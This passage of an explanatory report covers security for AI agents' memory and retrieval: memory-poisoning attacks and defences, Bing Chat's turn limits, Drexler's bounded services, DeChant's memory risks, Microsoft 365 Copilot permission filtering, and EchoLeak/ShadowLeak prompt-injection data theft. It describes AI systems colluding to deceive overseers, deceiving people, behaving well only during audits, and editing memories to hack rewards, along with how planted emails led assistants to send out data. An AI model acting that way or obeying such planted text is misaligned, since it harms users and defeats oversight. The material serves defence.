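A harness could instead ask the user before each write. None of these experiments measured how much that would help, or how often users would approve a false memory without reading it. One of Dash and colleagues' attacks waited for the user to give an ordinary affirmative reply and treated it as permission. It had the highest write rate on OpenClaw, 68%. The confirmation request would therefore have to come from the harness and show the exact memory and its source, so that a "yes" to something else couldn't count as approval. Users would also be interrupted more often, which led users in the permission experiments to tell their agents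 to stop asking.

Filters that look for prompt injections catch only some of these attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate facts or past experience. Another filter, DataFilter, caught 23% of attacks and flagged 53% of harmless inputs, which would make it useless in an office. Pulipaka and colleagues report much better detection, but their attacks contained instructions that a filter could detect, and a false statement about a company's network policy may not contain any.

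### Origin, facts and instructions

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a defence that considers where a memory came from. Their office assistants received false information in emails and calendar invitations. Across five memory systems with no defence, the assistants stored it about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The storage rate was high mostly because the systems save nearly everything.

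One version of the defence has a model score each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on several scales. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. The system then computes

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects the memory if the result is 0.6 or more. An instruction from an untrusted sender scores 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the system rejects it. The same instruction from a client scores 0.5 and passes. A false email address for a colleague scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if it comes from an untrusted sender. It also has to pass a test of usefulness, but a memory that the judge considers essential passes that test even if the judge has no trust in it.

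Torres and colleagues' own example of an attack is changing a colleague's address, which plants a false fact and not a command. Separating facts from instructions therefore helps against hostile commands but does little against false facts. In the tests, the version with this separation still let through most of the attacks.

In a stricter version, one model checks specifically whether a memory could do harm, and a second model checks for signs that the attack manipulated the first. This version let through an average of 15% of attacks with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It let through 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which couldn't apply the checklist reliably.

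Dash and colleagues recommend recording the origin of every memory but don't test it. The harness would have to record which message or file was in the context when the agent wrote the memory, because if the model wrote the label itself, it could repeat the attacker's claim that the information came from the user. Each copy or summary would also need the labels of its sources. Even accurate labels don't help if the attacker has taken over a colleague's account, because the false message then comes from a trusted source.

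### Screening at retrieval, and expiry

A second check can catch memories that got past the first. Torres and colleagues had a model drop retrieved memories that were irrelevant, contradicted trusted information, made unverifiable claims from untrusted senders, or gave instructions from a source the user had no reason to trust. Combined with the strict write policy, this check reduced the average attack success rate to below 12% for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama.

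The defence reduced measured performance only slightly. The researchers tested recall and tool use on a simulated working week that included changed deadlines and contact details. For A-MEM, the strict policy or the retrieval screen lowered the answers' word-overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models. Llama's score fell more because it blocked legitimate memories. Each save and retrieval also requires extra calls to a model. The attackers didn't know about the defence, so it may well be less effective against attackers who do, as was the case for the instructions that Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

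How suspicious a memory looks is an unreliable guide to whether it is dangerous. Pan and colleagues describe an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks odd but is harmless, while another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. To find the dangerous one, they neutralise one memory at a time, rerun the task from the same point, and check whether the agent's action changes and the harm disappears. Testing five memories takes five extra runs, which is too slow while a customer waits. Their system, DriftGuard, therefore does the reruns in advance and trains a smaller model to predict their results. This model gives each memory a risk score before the agent acts.

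The training needs cases in which the researchers already know which outcome is harmful. A correct new payment address would change the agent's action just as a false one does, so a change alone does not show harm. The accuracy of the predictions for an unfamiliar kind of attack depends on how closely the attack resembles those cases.

Expiry is the least tested of these defences. Deleting memories after a month would limit how long an attack lasts, which matters for systems like Letta, where age alone did little to weaken it. But the agent would also forget a user's allergy or standing preference unless the harness exempted it, and an attacker could try to make a false memory look like one of the exceptions. If the agent wrote an instruction down again in week three, the copy would start a new month unless it kept the original's expiry date.

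## Withholding persistent memory, from Bing Chat to proposals for agents

Filters and expiry dates reduce the number of bad memories that reach an agent. An operator can also keep no memories at all, or limit how much text builds up. Microsoft set such a limit in February 2023, soon after it released Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, to a first group of testers.

### Bing Chat's turn limits

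Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, wrote that a long conversation with Bing had unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep afterwards, as GeekWire reported. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft suspected that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Both explanations are consistent with how a chat works, since the model continues a transcript that still contains any earlier hostile exchange or strange reply.

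On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 turns per user per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to click a broom icon to clear the context and start a new topic. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* attributed the limits to confusion caused by very long sessions. It also reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

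The following week, Microsoft raised the caps to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, acknowledging in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that many users wanted longer chats back. The caps rose to 10 and 120 on 8 March (Digital Trends, *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, 2023) and had reached 30 and 300 by 1 June (Okemwa, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023). A session could then be twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first noticed the problem. A Microsoft executive credited steady engineering progress, so the cap seems to have been a stopgap while the company worked on the chatbot itself. Microsoft didn't report in its posts how often conversations failed with and without the cap, so it is hard to tell how much the cap achieved.

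In May, however, Microsoft (2023) announced a chat history that users could return to and said it was exploring ways to carry context from one chat into new ones.

### Four things "no memory" can mean

Bing's cap restricted what the model could take into account within one conversation, while most proposals for agents concern what information persists afterwards. People use "no memory" to mean at least four different measures, and an operator can adopt any of them without the others.

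| Measure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | A long transcript steering later replies | Notes can carry an error into the next session |
| No carry-over between sessions | A false or overbroad note affecting later work | One long session can go wrong by itself |
| No store shared between agents | One agent's bad note reaching the others directly | Each agent can still act on its own bad notes |
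| Memory that only the user can write | Notes that the agent writes, including those an attacker plants | The user can write a careless rule or paste in a hostile one |

An agent capped at five turns still has persistent memory if it keeps a file of notes, and one that works all day has none if it then loses everything. An unpersonalized Temporary Chat in ChatGPT carries over almost nothing. A programmer can get something like user-written memory in Claude Code by turning off the agent's own notes and keeping her instructions in CLAUDE.md. But CLAUDE.md is an ordinary file in the project, so she also has to deny the agent permission to edit it.

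Security advice already includes some of these measures. *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once it is no longer needed. RAND expects this to help prevent an AI system from reusing dangerous queries, exposing private data or acting on tool results from earlier sessions. Encryption has the least effect on an agent's behaviour, because it protects stored memory from theft but the agent can still act on any memory that the harness decrypts and puts in the prompt.

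### Drexler's bounded tasks

The simplest argument for withholding memory is that text the harness never supplies can't change what the model does. The experiments with ordinary and planted notes support this argument, because models that nearly always acted safely without a memory often acted unsafely with one.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that people could get the benefits of AI far more capable than today's from many services that each perform a limited task, instead of from one agent with lasting goals of its own. Drexler was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. He argued that this applies mainly to goals that concern the future. Google's translation system, for example,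 has no goal beyond translating a given sentence, and more intelligence wouldn't change that. For a task with a fixed scope and duration, acquiring resources for next year wastes computation, so developers who penalise such waste would tend to remove that kind of planning from the system.

Drexler then notes that no system can do a task that requires information it lacks, and no component can pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. Developers can therefore limit a system by controlling what information it receives, without understanding its inner workings. Computers also store memory separately from the process that performs a task, so developers can let a system work without letting it accumulate what it learns. Drexler lists checkpoint and restart as one method, which means saving a system in a known state and later returning it to that state. For a language model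 agent, that would mean discarding the transcript and notes after each job and starting the next job from the same instructions.

The services could still improve, because Drexler separates using a system from developing it. Developers could collect data from many tasks and build a better version. In the factory with three machines, a lesson from Tuesday's questions would reach workers only when somebody puts it into a new release. This is slower than letting the assistant take notes, but it lets the developer test the change first.

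This account fits translating a sentence better than it fits much of what people now ask agents to do. Fixing a programmer's list of 60 bugs is a long job, and the last fix may depend on the first. Drexler argues that practical tasks divide naturally into bounded ones, including the tasks of choosing, monitoring and upgrading the services. But if each agent is given only one bug, a person or another system has to keep track of the whole job. That coordinator has the memory that the agents lack, and the operator has to decide how far to trust it.

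Drexler doesn't claim that any particular control is necessary or sufficient, and he accepts that some tasks call for broad knowledge. Good translation, for example, may require some understanding of sport, history and human motives. In such cases, he expects safety to come from the narrowness of the task rather than from limits on what the system knows.

### Collusion between systems that check each other

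Memory also matters for a common plan to oversee advanced AI, in which some systems check the answers of others. Critics fear the systems would cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. Drexler replies that collusion gets harder as the systems become more numerous and varied, and when they share no history and each makes a single decision that few others can observe. A fixed copy of a model that starts each problem with no record of the previous one makes what he calls "history-blind, single-move decisions".

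He gives no numbers, but a simple repeated game shows why the history matters. Suppose two systems review each other's designs. A system that exposes a flaw the other has hidden earns 3 points, and if both keep quiet, each earns 2. Once either has exposed the other, both report everything and earn 1 point a round. In a single round, reporting earns 3 points and keeping quiet earns 2. Over ten rounds, keeping quiet earns 20 points, while reporting in the first round earns 3 + 9 × 1 = 12. Keeping quiet earns more over ten rounds only because the systems remember who reported whom. If the harness restores both to the same saved state before every design, each design is a single round for them, and reporting earns more.

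Deleting the record doesn't rule out collusion. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so they may well make the same choice without communicating. For this reason Drexler recommends diverse systems with different information and opposing objectives, rather than relying on missing memory alone. A more radical objection is that very intelligent systems could cooperate by predicting one another's choices, even with no shared past. Drexler answered in 2019 that systems this capable would also infer that some of the others had the job of catching them, and would recognise that deception was risky.

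Drexler returned to the subject in a 2022 essay called *Applying superintelligence without collusion*. In online comments, he says that his argument doesn't assume any limit on intelligence, and that rejecting a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem". He also suggests that systems with limited time and resources could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and testing one another's plans for weaknesses. It is reasonable to ask for a proof from people who call collusion inevitable. But an operator who relies on the checks needs evidence that they work, and the lack of a proof that collusion is inevitable doesn't provide it.

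### DeChant's four risks

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) deals with memory more directly. DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes four risks of agents having records of particular events they took part in after their release.

The first is deception. An agent can deny having done something without remembering anything, but to keep up a deception for weeks, it has to keep track of both what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment that put GPT-4 under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation. The model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about persistent memory, because a scratchpad can work within a single session, and deleting everything afterwards wouldn't prevent that kind of deception.

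An agent may also remember things its user would prefer it to forget. One member of a household could use a robot's memories to spy on the others, and the company that rents out the robot, or a government, could use them to watch the whole family. Withholding memory deals with this risk fairly well, because the robot keeps no record for anyone to look at later, but the company would also have to delete its own copies.

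DeChant's third risk is that memory makes agents unpredictable, since nobody knows in advance what an agent will experience or how it will use the experience. In his example, a household robot sees its owner go to the neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot goes into the neighbour's flat by itself, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. DeChant also compares retrieved memories to examples in prompts. Several hundred examples of bad behaviour can override a model's safety training, and a harness might assemble such a collection by accident from an agent's past. Liang and colleagues later found that a single harmless-looking note could change how carefully an agent acted.

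The last risk concerns situational awareness, a model's ability to connect its general knowledge with its own circumstances, including whether people are testing it. An agent that remembers earlier safety audits could learn when they happen or what they contain, and behave well only during them. If the agent keeps no memory between sessions, it can't compare this week's odd request with last month's. It may still recognise a test from its wording, or from descriptions of similar tests in its training data.

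DeChant acknowledged that many of these risks hadn't yet appeared in deployed models. The 2026 experiments support his worry about unpredictable use of memory, but they didn't test whether agents use memory to sustain a long deception or evade audits. For those two risks, the case for withholding memory still rests mostly on reasoning about what an agent would need to do either.

### Records for people and memories for agents

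DeChant thinks memory can also make agents safer, so he doesn't propose a ban. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they need a history of its actions. They also have to establish what it did before they can explain why. Under an export agreement, an agent's memories might show that nobody had used it for a forbidden military purpose.

Most of these benefits come from keeping a record, whether or not the agent can read it. A harness can save every message and tool result where the agent can't access them. An auditor can then search the record or have a separate model answer questions about it. DeChant argues that well-structured memories could be more useful than simple logs, which is plausible for someone reviewing a year of work. But a summary may omit an important action, so an auditor would still want the full log.

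One of DeChant's observations favours withholding. An agent with internet access can look up nearly any public fact, including facts its developer left out of its training data, but its own history isn't widely available. If the operator controls the records, the agent's past is therefore the easiest information to keep from it.

### A rule against agents editing their memories

Instead of a ban, DeChant proposes four principles:

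1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Memories should be in a format that users can detach from the rest of the system.
4. Agents shouldn't be able to edit their memories.

Notes in plain text files satisfy the first three fairly well. A user can read, edit or delete a Claude Code note without changing the model. But being able to read the notes is a limited safeguard, because in experiments by Liang and colleagues, notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow did almost as much harm as the broadest ones.

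Many current systems, including Claude Code, MemGPT and ChatGPT, break the fourth principle by letting a model rewrite stored memories. Generative Agents comes closer to following it, because its harness adds observations to a stream that the agents can't erase.

DeChant's reason for the rule is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the work that the score should measure. If an agent's reward depends on what it reports from memory, changing the memory may be easier than working better. Some developers now train models to manage memory for reward. Lam and colleagues describe Memory-R1, a system that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach a model when to add, update or delete a memory. In their general account of such training, the developer adjusts the model to maximise

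J = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* at step *t*, and the actions include changes to memory as well as steps in the task. E is the average over many runs. The factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps later is worth 0.35, so saving a note can be worthwhile even if it brings no immediate reward. But a false note that raises the score is worth as much as an accurate one unless the developer builds accuracy into the reward.

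DeChant's rule can be read in two ways. He accepts that something has to shape a memory when it forms, and asks that the agent leave it intact afterwards. On this reading, an agent could write a note once but never change it. This wouldn't have prevented the note that turned permission to delete some benchmark files into a rule against ever asking, because that note was too broad from the start, and the agent couldn't have corrected it later. But DeChant also writes that an agent shouldn't be able to add memories, which would rule out self-written notes altogether and let only transcripts saved by the harness and instructions from the user carry over. That would remove the bad notes, but transcripts also led to unsafe actions, usually less often than notes did.

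A compromise would be to keep both a log and notes. The harness would append every event to a log that the agent can search but not alter, and the agent would write notes that cite entries in the log. When a note did not match the log entry it cited, the harness could supply the entry. Users could still delete log entries, as DeChant's second principle requires, such as those containing a hostile message.

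### Memory in long sessions, files and messages

Turning off an agent's notes may not stop it from pursuing a plan for a long time. A million-token context can hold a great deal of work, and compaction lets a session continue after the context fills up by replacing earlier material with a summary. If a company forbids carry-over between sessions but lets one session run for a month, the agent could still pursue a plan for that month. The company also has to limit how long a session lasts and delete the summaries when it ends.

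DeChant doubts that long contexts will replace memory, because they are costly, accuracy declines as they grow, and some agents may eventually run for decades. These are good reasons to expect developers to keep building memory systems. They are less reassuring about safety, because a harmful plan may take only an afternoon, which a long context could cover without persistent memory.

Ordinary work also leaves traces that a later session can read. Suppose the programmer has turned off Claude Code's notes. On Monday the agent can't get a payment test to pass, so it adds the comment "Unreliable, skip before release" above the test. On Tuesday a new session opens the file and skips the test. The comment has served as a memory note, and it can mislead her colleagues as well. A description attached to a code change, an open ticket or an email can have the same effect. The agent need not be trying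 to get around the rule, since programmers routinely leave comments for one another. Even Bing Chat could in principle have found records of its past conversations this way, because it drew on a web index and testers were blogging about them.

Separate agents can pass on information in the same way. If two agents share a folder or message board, either can leave text that changes what the other does, even if neither keeps its own notes.

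Checkpoint and restart would close these routes if the operator restored the agent's whole environment, including its files and accounts. But this would also erase the repaired code that the user of a coding agent wants to keep. The operator can instead let the agent work on a copy of the project and have a person or a separate program approve each change before it reaches the original. The reviewer would have to read the comments as carefully as the code, because the next agent will use both. Blocking email and the open web closes further routes but removes tools the agent may need.

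### Lost corrections and repeated work

If an agent remembers nothing between sessions, its user has to repeat her corrections. Repeating five corrections at the start of each session, at 30 seconds each, would take 50 minutes a week for a user who runs 20 sessions, and on some days she would probably forget one. If she can put the corrections in a file that only she can edit, she writes them once, so user-written memory handles stable preferences with little effort. It helps less with things she never knew, such as the three approaches the agent tried before one worked.

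An agent that starts each session without memory also has to repeat its own work. In He's test with review articles, the agent read more than twice as many tokens in its second session without a note as with one, though the saving depends on how much of the earlier work the new task needs. Repetition can also be dangerous. For example, an agent that deletes a shared file on Monday may delete its replacement on Tuesday because it has no record of the user explaining the mistake.

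The main experiments on harm can't show whether withholding memory is worth these drawbacks. Liang and colleagues chose tasks on which memory couldn't help, while benchmarks such as MemoryArena reward useful memories and don't count unsafe actions. An operator therefore has to judge by the kind of work. For translating a contract or checking an invoice, the request can contain everything the agent needs, so little is lost by starting without memory. In a software project that lasts for months, starting without memory every day would waste much of what the agent had learned, and a searchable log that it can't alter would be a better choice.

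The two arrangements can also be combined in one job. An agent that plans a company's purchases could keep its notes from month to month, while a second agent that sends the money starts each payment with only the invoice and the company's current rules. A careless permission in the planner's notes would then never reach the second agent.

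## Microsoft 365 Copilot and limits on what an assistant may retrieve

An agent that pays invoices can work from one invoice and a page of rules. Most office assistants can retrieve far more, because people want to ask them about anything they have written or received. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, such as Word, Outlook and Teams, can search an employee's emails, files, chats and meetings. Its main safeguard is permission filtering, which restricts retrieval to documents the user is allowed to read.

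### From a question to a prompt

Suppose Mara, who buys parts for a manufacturer, asks Copilot what delivery date a supplier promised. Microsoft describes roughly these steps:

1. The program she is using sends her question to Copilot.
2. Copilot searches for material that bears on the question and adds it to the prompt. Microsoft calls this grounding.
3. The language model writes an answer from the expanded prompt.
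4. Copilot checks the answer for security, privacy and compliance, sometimes after further searches, and returns it to Mara.

The search combines keywords with embeddings, much as the factory's document assistant could. Microsoft keeps one index of the text files on a company's shared SharePoint sites and another for each user's own mailbox and documents. The search runs under Mara's identity, so it should return only items she could open herself.

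The prompt can also contain files the user attaches, web results, and the user's profile and preferences. The Work IQ button controls whether Copilot may use the user's work data, and Microsoft turns it on by default for people with a full licence. With the button off, Copilot can still use the other sources.

Microsoft says it doesn't train the underlying models on customers' data. A company's private files therefore reach the model only through the prompt, unlike public facts it learned in training, so limiting retrieval can keep those files from the model.

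### Sensitivity labels

Permissions determine whether Mara can open a file. A sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", shows how carefully people should handle the file and can also encrypt it. Encryption comes with separate rights to view and copy the text, and according to Microsoft, Copilot needs both to summarise the file. A company can also add data loss prevention rules, which restrict how programs use certain content. The table gives the main cases in Microsoft's documentation for a user who can open the item.

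| Protection | What Copilot can do |
|---|---|
| Label without encryption | Use the text and display the label |
| Encryption with rights to view and copy | Use the text |
| Encryption with the right to view only | Link to the item but not summarise it |
| Data loss prevention rule that covers the label | Link to the item but not summarise it |
| Double Key Encryption, for the most sensitive data | Nothing |

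As the first row shows, marking a file "Confidential" doesn't by itself keep it away from the assistant. A label on a SharePoint site doesn't carry over to the files in it, and Copilot doesn't recognise labels that protect Teams chats. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted text from the open tab even if the user has no right to copy it, unless the company has set up data loss prevention there.

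In early 2026, the limit in the fourth row of the table failed in practice. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot Chat had been summarising emails labelled confidential, despite rules meant to prevent it. The bug, first identified on 21 January, affected the Sent and Draft folders but not inboxes. Sent messages often quote the ones they answer, so the bug presumably exposed some incoming text too.

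Microsoft confirmed the problem and blamed "a code issue". In a statement printed in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, it said that the user had written the emails, that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that it had deployed a fix to enterprise customers worldwide. None of these reports describes one employee reading another's mail, although the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the bug led to privacy breaches. According to TechInformed, the public incident record doesn't give the number of companies or emails affected, or the date the fault began.

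Microsoft's defence is accurate but incomplete, because the company had promised two protections and only one held. Suppose Mara drafts a confidential email about replacing a supplier. A month later she asks Copilot for a briefing on that supplier, Copilot uses the draft, and she forwards the briefing to a colleague. Mara was entitled to read everything Copilot used, but the rule was still supposed to keep the draft out of the briefing.

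### Files that too many people can open

Permission filtering also depends on the permissions being right, and in many companies they give people access to more than their work requires, a problem called oversharing. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, attributes most oversharing to configuration rather than malice. Common causes are sites open to the whole company, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's.

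For example, someone in the personnel department saves a salary spreadsheet on a site that every employee can open. This does no harm for three years, because nobody else knows where the file is. Then a new employee asks Copilot what people in his team earn. The search finds the spreadsheet by its meaning, the permission check passes because he is allowed to open the file, and the salaries appear in the answer. Before Copilot, files that should have been protected by permissions were partly protected by being hard to find. Microsoft acknowledges the problem in its deployment guide, where it describes oversharing as one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

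Not all careless sharing makes a file searchable across the company. If an employee creates a link that works for everyone in the company, the file becomes searchable only for people who have clicked the link.

The lasting remedy is to correct the permissions, but a large company may have thousands of sites to review. In the meantime, an administrator can narrow the search. One method, Restricted SharePoint Search, limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of approved sites. According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), the feature closed to new users on 31 July and will end by 31 January 2027.

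Microsoft now directs customers to other controls, chiefly Restricted Content Discovery, which lets an administrator hide chosen sites from Copilot and company-wide search. *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) explains that Copilot can't put a file in its prompt if the search doesn't return it. People with access can still open the files directly. Until this summer, a hidden file could still appear in Copilot for anyone who had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was removing this exception.

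The replacement leaves a site available to Copilot unless an administrator hides it, whereas a list of approved sites excludes any site that nobody has reviewed. Administrators therefore have to find sensitive files, such as a salary spreadsheet, before other employees do. Microsoft provides reports that help, for instance by listing sites that unusually many people can open.

Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that hiding too many sites leaves Copilot with less to draw on and leads to inaccurate or incomplete results. For a site with over 500,000 items, the change can take more than a week to reach the search index, and sensitive data such as salaries may remain discoverable until then. Restricted Access Control is stricter and blocks everyone outside a chosen group from the site. It applies to people as well as Copilot, so it may interrupt somebody's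 work.

### Filtering before and after the search

A company that builds its own assistant has to add permission filtering to its vector database. It usually stores each passage with a list of the people or groups who may read it. The harness looks up the user's groups in the company's login system, not in the prompt, and the database compares them with each passage's list.

The simplest design searches first and filters afterwards. Suppose Mara may read 5% of the documents, and that permission has nothing to do with relevance. The database returns the ten closest documents, and the harness removes the ones she may not read. On average this leaves

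10 × 0.05 = 0.5

documents, or half a document per question. The chance that none of the ten survives is 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. In those cases the assistant reports that it found nothing, even though thousands of documents that Mara may read are sitting in the database and some of them may contain the answer.

Fetching more results helps. If the database returns 200, ten remain on average after filtering, but about 45% of searches still end up with fewer than ten. For a 95% chance of at least ten, it has to return about 310.

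In practice, permission and relevance are correlated. Buyers mostly ask about purchasing and are allowed to read most purchasing documents, so filtering after retrieval often works better than this calculation suggests. It works worst when someone asks about a subject that is mostly off limits, because nearly all the top results are then documents they aren't allowed to read.

Filtering before the search avoids the shortage, because the database ranks only documents that Mara may read and returns the ten best, but it is harder to do quickly. If each embedding in an HNSW index has 16 links, on average only 0.8 of them lead to something she may read, so a search confined to those links would soon get stuck. The search can instead pass through forbidden embeddings without adding them to the results. If the permitted set is small, the database can also skip the index and compare the query with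 every permitted passage. Mara may read 50,000 of the million passages, and checking them all would take about 5 milliseconds at the speed Malkov and Yashunin measured for a full comparison.

| | Filter after the search | Filter before or during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted results from a request for ten | 0.5 on average | Ten, if the search finds them |
| Effect on the index | None | Needs support for filtered search |
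| Main weakness | Misses documents the user may read | Relies on the index's copy of the permissions |

That last weakness matters when permissions change. If Mara leaves a project on Monday and the index copies permissions only once a night, she can search the project's files for the rest of the day. A careful design therefore filters before the search, then rechecks permissions for the ten results with the system that holds the files, which adds only ten quick lookups.

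In either design, the filter has to finish before the harness builds the prompt. Telling the model not to reveal what the user isn't cleared to see can't replace the filter, because a prompt injection or a cleverly worded question may get the text out.

### Embeddings need the same protection as text

Embeddings are not safe to store just anywhere. Although the numbers mean nothing to a person, a program can often turn them back into words, as Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Their method generates a guess at the text, embeds it, compares the result with the stolen embedding, corrects the guess, and repeats. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly and extracted patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages were much harder to recover word for word.

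That attack required training a separate model for each embedding model. A follow-up, *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), describes a method that needs no such training, as long as the attacker can run the embedding model on new texts. It recovers the main content of a passage, though not necessarily its wording, and the main content is usually what an attacker wants from a salary list or a diagnosis.

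A company should therefore treat an embedding as a copy of the passage it represents. The same people should have access to both, backups of the database need the same encryption as the files, and deleting a document should also delete its embeddings. A supplier that hosts only the vectors still holds the company's text, in a form that takes a little work to read.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Copilot while every permission check worked correctly. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the attack, describes it as the first real-world exploit of its kind against a deployed language model system that required no click from the victim. The vulnerability is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711.

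*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot that combined four features, each of which an assistant might have for good reasons. An outsider could email the user, Copilot could search the company's private content on the user's behalf, the model could follow instructions in text it had retrieved, and information could leave through a request to an outside address. In the researchers' demonstration, the hostile email caused Copilot to retrieve other data and encode it in a request that the attacker could observe.

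Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known use against customers.

The user was allowed to read both the attacker's email, which was addressed to her, and the private files, so a permission filter would let both through. The harm came from putting them together in a context from which data could be sent out. The model processes everything in its context as a single text, so it may take an instruction from one part and apply it to another.

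Permission filtering still reduced the damage. Microsoft points out that an attacker who gets a prompt injection into a user's Copilot can reach only what that user can reach. This is a good reason to correct oversharing even in a company whose staff are all trustworthy, because an attacker could reach a file open to everyone through any employee's inbox. The filtering protects less when the targeted employee has access to sensitive files, as a finance director would.

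Other assistants combined these ingredients too. ShadowLeak, another demonstration from 2025, used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so the user's browser and company network might show no trace of the transfer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it on real victims.

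### Access that depends on the task and the context

Microsoft's permission check tests whether the user may read a document. EchoLeak and the confidential drafts both passed it, so a safer assistant has to check at least two more things before it retrieves anything.

The first is what the task requires. If Mara asks for a summary of one supplier's email, Copilot needs that email and perhaps the thread around it, but not the other 50,000 passages she is allowed to read. She can impose such a limit herself by turning off Work IQ and attaching the email, but Work IQ is on by default and she has to remember to do this every time.

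The other is what the context already contains. Once the harness has loaded text from an outsider, it could refuse to add private files, or add them but block every way of sending data out until the user approves. An unofficial copy of newer Microsoft documentation describes a data loss prevention option of the first kind, which grounds Copilot's answers only in trusted internal content to reduce the risk of prompt injection. That would block many hostile emails, but it would also prevent Mara from asking Copilot what her supplier wrote, which is a large part of her job.

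Mixing sources also affects who may read the answer. If an answer draws on documents d₁ and d₂, and R(d) is the set of people allowed to read a document, the answer is safe only for people who may read both:

R(answer) = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂)

Suppose 40 people may read a finance report, 15 may read a legal opinion, and three may read both. Only those three should be able to read a memo based on both documents. But a new document created with Copilot inherits only the highest-priority label among its sources. If the legal label ranks higher, the memo gets only that label's protection, and the 12 people who may read the legal opinion but not the finance report could open the memo if somebody sent it to them.

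Group conversations raise the same difficulty. Channel Agent, an assistant for Teams channels, checks the permissions of the person who asks a question but not those of the other members, so it may summarise a file in front of people who can't open it. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators switch the agent off.

### CaMeL, and the price of enforcing the limits

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a system called CaMeL that enforces limits of this kind in software, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose Mara asks an assistant to send the production manager the delivery date from a supplier's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

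1. A planning model sees only Mara's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts a date and sends the date to the production manager.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the date. It has no tools, so it can't search or send anything even if the email tells it to.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before every action it checks that record against the company's policies, and it blocks the action or asks Mara if they conflict.

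If the email contains a hidden instruction to find contracts and send them to a stranger, the plan does not change, because the planning model wrote it without reading the email. The task fixes what the agent searches for, and the record of origins limits where the results can go, whether or not a model recognises the attack.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and typically used nearly three times as many tokens. Completing seven fewer tasks in a hundred seems acceptable for a company whose assistant reads strangers' emails alongside the company's contracts, though the extra tokens may matter more on routine work.

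The benchmark doesn't measure the work of writing the policies and keeping them up to date. If the policies are too strict, Mara will get frequent requests for approval. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the retrieved text is true. A hostile supplier can still put a false date in the email, and the production manager will receive the false date. The design also works poorly for requests such as "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", because the planning model would have to read the email to make a plan.

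## Deep Ignorance and limits on what a model learns

Permission filtering can't hide what a model learned from public text in training. To limit that knowledge, a developer has to change what the model learns.

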